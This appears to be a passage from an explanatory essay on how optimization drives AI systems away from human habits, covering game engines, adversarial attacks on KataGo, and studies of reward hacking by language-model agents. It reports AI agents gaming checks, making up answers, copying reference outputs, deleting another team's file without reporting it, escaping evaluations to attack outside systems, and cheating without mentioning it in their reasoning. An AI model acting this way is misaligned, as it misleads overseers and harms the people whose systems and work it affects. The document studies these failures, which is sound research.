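As search is allowed to depart further from the choices of a network trained on human games, the program first plays more like people and then less. People look ahead, so a program that doesn't makes mistakes they would avoid. Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the network alone and still predicted human play better than the network did.

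For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues used a KL penalty with weight λ to keep the search close to human play. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it did about 5% better than search with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. This small penalty may have helped because the other players in the test were imitations of humans.

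These agents started below the level of the people they imitated, so the results cover improvement towards expert play. They can't show whether a program far above that level could improve further without departing from human habits.

### Perfect play in the endgame

For chess positions with only a few pieces left, a computer can work out what unlimited search would choose. It starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards, marking the positions that lead to checkmate in one move, then two, and so on. This produces a tablebase, a complete list of positions with the correct result and a best move for each. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts this with ordinary engines, which play well in any position but usually can't guarantee that a move is right. Tablebases now give the true argmax for every position with up to seven pieces, including kings.

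The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that perfect play can look highly "artificial", with counter-intuitive moves. Some seven-piece chess positions are forced wins that take more than 500 moves. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with king and queen against king and rook, a standard textbook win, while an early tablebase chose the defending moves. He failed to win within the 50 moves allowed and succeeded only on a second attempt, after studying the ending.

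In easy endings, a grandmaster and a tablebase both win, and the only difference is that the tablebase may need fewer moves. Tablebase play also seems strange partly because of how tablebases break ties. Chess has only three results, so a winning position often has several winning moves that are equally good under the rules. A program that stored only which moves kept the win could shuffle its pieces indefinitely. Tablebases therefore also count the moves to checkmate or some other milestone, and the fastest win may be one no person would find.

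People can have good reasons to avoid the engine's choice. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, measured how many reasonable moves a player has to choose from along an engine's best line. Most players struggle with lines that offer many alternatives, especially in nearly equal positions, which make up about two-thirds of all positions. Engines also hold positions that people lose. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), players who were at least a pawn ahead after 20 moves by each side won about 71% of human games and 59% of engine games. The best move for a real player depends on how well both sides will play afterwards.

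### Positions that superhuman Go programs misjudge

Go has far more possible positions than any program could visit, and strong programs have large blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

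These attackers win by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, even though they play Go poorly. Most famously, they let it build a ring of stones that it doesn't protect until too late. The same attack beats other superhuman programs that the attackers weren't trained against, and human experts can learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

The attack still worked when KataGo searched more, even at ten million simulations per move. This is probably because the positions the attack creates rarely came up in self-play, so KataGo's network misjudges them, and the search relies on that network to evaluate positions.

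KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, and another version won 56% against a later update at 65,536 simulations. Similarly, DORA beat top human players at two-player Diplomacy, but a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

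KataGo was far better than any human, yet a simple strategy could beat it, which supports the claim that real agents fall far short of the argmax. But the result counts against relying on limited search for safety. The attacking programs also examined only a tiny share of possible games, and they found the weakness because their training rewarded them for beating KataGo.

### How people's play has changed

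The gap between people and engines can also shrink because people change. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in their games.

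Memorizing the programs' usual moves can't fully explain the improvement. The human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, also improved, and so did moves late enough in the game that the position was almost certainly new to the players.

Before AlphaGo, professionals' moves that took a game outside all recorded sequences were on average about 0.61 points worse than their other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points. How strange a move seems therefore depends on when it is judged, and professionals who have studied a program for years may find its moves ordinary.

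More recent work suggests the changes were partly temporary. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reviews evidence from four centuries of Go records and reports that, by comparison, superhuman AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo. Other effects seem to have lasted. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compares professional games from 1980 to 2026 and finds that, since the arrival of AI, players maintain positions in which the outcome in one area depends more on the outcomes in others, as in engines' games.

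*Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey of chess experts in which 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the diversity of playing styles. If they are right, engines and people choose the same moves more often today partly because people have learned from engines, so a high match rate is weaker evidence that engines find humanlike moves on their own.

### Why an odd move need not be a harmful one

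Move 37 was unusual but did no harm, because winning was both the program's objective and what its designers wanted. When a chess or Go program departs from human habits and wins more often, the departure is an improvement. A higher score doesn't establish this for the clinic's scheduling program, because the score is only a proxy for what the clinic wants.

A small change to what people want can make a good Go move harmful. Suppose one move gives a 95% chance of winning by a single point, and another gives a 90% chance of winning by 20. A program that maximizes its chance of winning chooses the first. If a sponsor pays for each point of the winning margin and nothing for a loss, the first move earns payment for 0.95 points on average, and the second for 18. More search won't correct this, since the program is already choosing the best move by its own objective. The move may also look ordinary,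 in which case a monitor that blocks unusual moves would allow it, even though it would have blocked move 37.

Games therefore provide evidence about how far optimization moves a system from human habits, but much less about how much damage the optimization causes. Most work outside games depends on other people's expectations, so Diplomacy is a closer comparison than chess. But even in Diplomacy, the rules restrict every agent to legal moves, and an agent with access to a company's computers has no such restriction.

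## Whether more capable AI agents exploit flawed objectives more often

An agent that runs programs on a company's computers can often raise its score without doing its task. If more capable agents search more widely, they should find more ways to do this, and bounded search should protect people less with each generation of models. In controlled experiments, larger or more heavily trained agents tend to exploit flawed objectives more often, but some of the most capable models available in late 2026 have among the lowest rates of cheating.

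### Larger agents in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, Covid policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, optimizing the proxy reduced the true reward. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour once the network reached a certain size.

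In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy they reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose the 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if the agent's car stays on the slip road, and all 21 travel at 20 if it merges. The average speed is then 23.8 if the car stops and 20 if it merges, so the agent gets a higher reward for stopping, although the car never completes its journey.

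Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimization power as the range of policies it can effectively search, and treat network size as one influence on that range. They didn't measure how many policies each agent tried. Braking is a very simple behaviour that a small network could presumably produce. The larger networks may therefore have been better at learning which available behaviour scored best, rather than having more behaviours to choose from.

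In other results from the same work, more capable agents did not always earn a higher proxy reward, and the true reward did not always fall when the proxy reward rose. When agents could control acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more points in the real game. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe and had nothing to shoot.

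### Training and thinking time

Pan and colleagues' agents were small networks trained from scratch. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models on eight tasks where they could easily score well by doing something the designers don't want. In one task, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the files describing the agent's tasks is empty. The checking program checks only the answer's format, so the agent can make up an answer.

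One comparison covered four pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. This training raised the rate of exploitation in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% on coding tasks and by 43% on other tasks.

The models had practised on coding problems during training, and they may have earned rewards for similar exploits. They may also have picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Part of the increase occurred because some models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat until they had more training.

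Varying how much reasoning a model does is a more direct test of search, because the model stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared reasoning budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for some models, and low and high reasoning settings for others. All six models exploited the tasks more often at the higher setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also exploited at least one task less often with more reasoning. For example, the Claude models recorded invalid sales less often with more reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

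The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploit rates when they didn't reason. If these exploits came from examining many options, that setting should have produced the fewest. A model may instead make up a missing answer out of a habit of filling in every answer, and notice the problem only if it reasons first. A system can cheat in this way by repeating learned behaviour, without searching, since people also record invalid sales and make up missing answers.

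Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that take little skill, so their tasks can't show whether longer reasoning uncovers difficult loopholes. One would expect reasoning to have a weak effect when the loophole is already obvious.

### The obvious loophole and the one that takes a search

In June 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that some models, especially o3, often exploited the scoring on its research engineering tasks. In one task, a model must speed up a program that trains a network while keeping the trained network almost identical to a reference version. The quickest method is to copy the reference version and skip the training. METR found that o3 cheated in nearly every attempt at this task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent replication in which o3 cheated in all 10 runs.

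Copying the file takes almost no time, so it scores close to the maximum. It is also one of the first ideas a programmer would have. The same option is therefore both typical and nearly the best by the score, whereas the objection about typical plans assumes that the highest-scoring options are far from anything an agent normally considers. Limiting the agent to a single plan wouldn't help if copying is the first plan it thinks of.

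AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches widely for mathematical constructions. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it combines language models with an evolutionary algorithm and automatic scoring. Its users found that it also exploited checkers that were too lenient. Suppose someone asks for an arrangement of points with many equal distances, and the checker treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than a billionth. Placing all the points within a ten-billionth of each other would pass the check, because every distance would be almost zero. A search that keeps whatever scores well would keep this arrangement, even though a person who understood the problem wouldn't consider it a solution.

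Squeezing all the points together and never leaving the slip road are extreme solutions in small, harmless option spaces. Copying a file and recording an invalid sale are ordinary shortcuts of a kind that designers can easily foresee. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known examples of reward hacking as typically "benign but unintended". We can therefore learn a good deal about whether an agent will follow its designers' intentions from evidence that it takes ordinary shortcuts, but little about how far it would go to get a higher score.

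### When an agent can't succeed honestly

If an agent stops at the first plan that passes a check, how often it cheats depends on whether honest plans are available. Suppose 10% of the plans it draws complete the task honestly and 0.1% pass the check by cheating. The first plan that passes will be a cheat about 1% of the time. If the task can't be done honestly, an agent that keeps drawing until a plan passes will always cheat, after 1,000 draws on average. If it is limited to at most 20 draws, it will cheat about 2% of the time.

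Simon noticed that an agent may consider more options when it can't find a satisfactory one. A modest standard limits the search only if the agent can meet it or will report that it can't.

In three of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, the model couldn't succeed honestly. With an instruction to skip any problem they couldn't solve, OpenAI's and xAI's models cheated much less often over the three tasks, while other models' rates stayed about the same or rose slightly. On the task with the empty file, the instruction brought every model's rate below 3% except that of xAI's Grok, which was 7%. This supports giving agents an acceptable way to stop, though it didn't work equally well for all models.

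In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to beat a strong chess engine. Some reasoning models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. For a language model that plays chess badly, tampering may be the only way to win, so the result doesn't show that the model would tamper in a game it could win fairly.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. A model kept trying to get around the problem, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity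 evaluation and attacked another company's systems, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

These cases are much better evidence about extreme solutions than an invented answer. The agents kept going after the ordinary methods had failed, and did things well outside the task. But both cases happened in hacking tests, where breaking into systems was already part of the job, so we can't tell from them how often an agent doing office work would go as far.

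### Large differences between current models

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which can help test whether the strongest models cheat most. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

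| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, yet they are near the top of this table. The later Gemini and Claude Opus models also cheated less than the earlier ones. The small differences may be due to chance, since the interval (95% or similar) around Claude Opus 5.5's rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between 1% and 60%.

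AISI's security tests also showed no clear relationship between capability and cheating, though every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. An earlier comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, used variations on the chess test and three other scenarios. It found that o3 cheated by far the most, while Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7.

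These comparisons don't contradict the experiments in which training raised the rate of exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, whereas models from different companies differ both in capability and in how much their developers did to discourage cheating. Greater capability could raise the rate in every case while other training lowers it by more.

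### Finding a loophole and deciding to use it

An agent exploits a loophole only if it finds the loophole and then uses it:

P(exploits) = P(finds) × P(uses it, having found it)

Suppose one model finds a loophole in 80% of runs and uses 1% of the loopholes it finds, while a second model finds a loophole in 1% of runs and uses 80% of those it finds. Both cheat in 0.8% of runs. If better search lets both models find a loophole in every run, the first will cheat in 1% of runs and the second in 80%. A low cheating rate today is therefore reassuring only if it comes from an unwillingness to cheat.

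GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate probably comes from training that gave it different aims or habits from Gemini 3.8 Flash, rather than from failing to notice loopholes. Flash cheated in most of its runs on the same test, so many of the loopholes must be easy to find, and a stronger model like Astra should be able to find them too. Astra may prefer to do the task properly, or it may just tend to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Cheating rates from tests can't distinguish between these two explanations.

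Varying an agent's instructions helps separate its ability to find loopholes from its tendency to use them, because telling it not to cheat doesn't make a loophole harder to find. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Most of the cheating must therefore have depended on the models' tendency to use loopholes.

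Cheating fell by about three-quarters overall after a warning, but four models cheated more, and models that had searched the internet for solutions now tended to probe the testing system instead. The case is mild, but it resembles Yudkowsky's enchanted broom, which builds helpers when its makers forbid it to carry heavy loads. It suggests that forbidding a list of methods can steer an agent towards methods that aren't on the list.

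In the repetition of METR's experiment, telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference network made no difference. Adding that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced cheating from 10 of 10 runs to 3 of 10. This may be because disqualification threatens the score itself, which would matter to an agent like evaluation-child, who wants high ratings. Ten runs are too few to establish this, and the model may have just taken the stronger wording more seriously.

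Other experiments change how easily an agent can find the cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any record of their teammates' work existed. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

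So some agents with low rates would cheat readily once they saw a method. Limiting each agent's search gives little protection in such a group, because once one agent finds a cheat, all the others can easily copy it. Seeing a cheat may also suggest that cheating is acceptable. Vaid tested this by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, while a smaller majority copied one labelled as rejected. The agents saw the same method each time, so the difference came from their willingness to use it.

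Reading a model's written reasoning could in principle show whether it noticed a loophole and chose not to use it. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention a loophole is weak evidence that the model hadn't found it. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would count as cheating, then took it anyway.

### Systematic and random failures

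The argument from extreme solutions predicts a particular kind of failure, in which an agent keeps pushing towards the same wrong result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail in this way or just unpredictably. They ran models many times on the same task and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the clinic's director wants 65 hours of treatment a week. One program always schedules 75. Another schedules 55 or 75 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first program's error is all bias, because it makes the same mistake every time. The second averages 65 hours, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

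They tested models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they split a model's answers to the same question by length, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so harder questions needing more thought can't be the only reason. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so the pattern may come from particular attempts in which the model's reasoning wanders, rather than from long reasoning itself.

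In a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but their errors tended to become less coherent on the hardest questions, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

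This supports the view that capable agents need not behave like relentless maximizers, because an agent that changes direction at random is less likely to carry out a long and strange plan. But Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks had no significant flaws, so the experiments don't test what happens when the objective is flawed. They worry that the bias from a badly specified objective would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

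Random failures can also become systematic if someone chooses the highest-scoring answer from several. If the director asks the second program for five schedules and keeps the one that treats the most patients, she will get 75 hours of treatment about 97% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers instead reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged.
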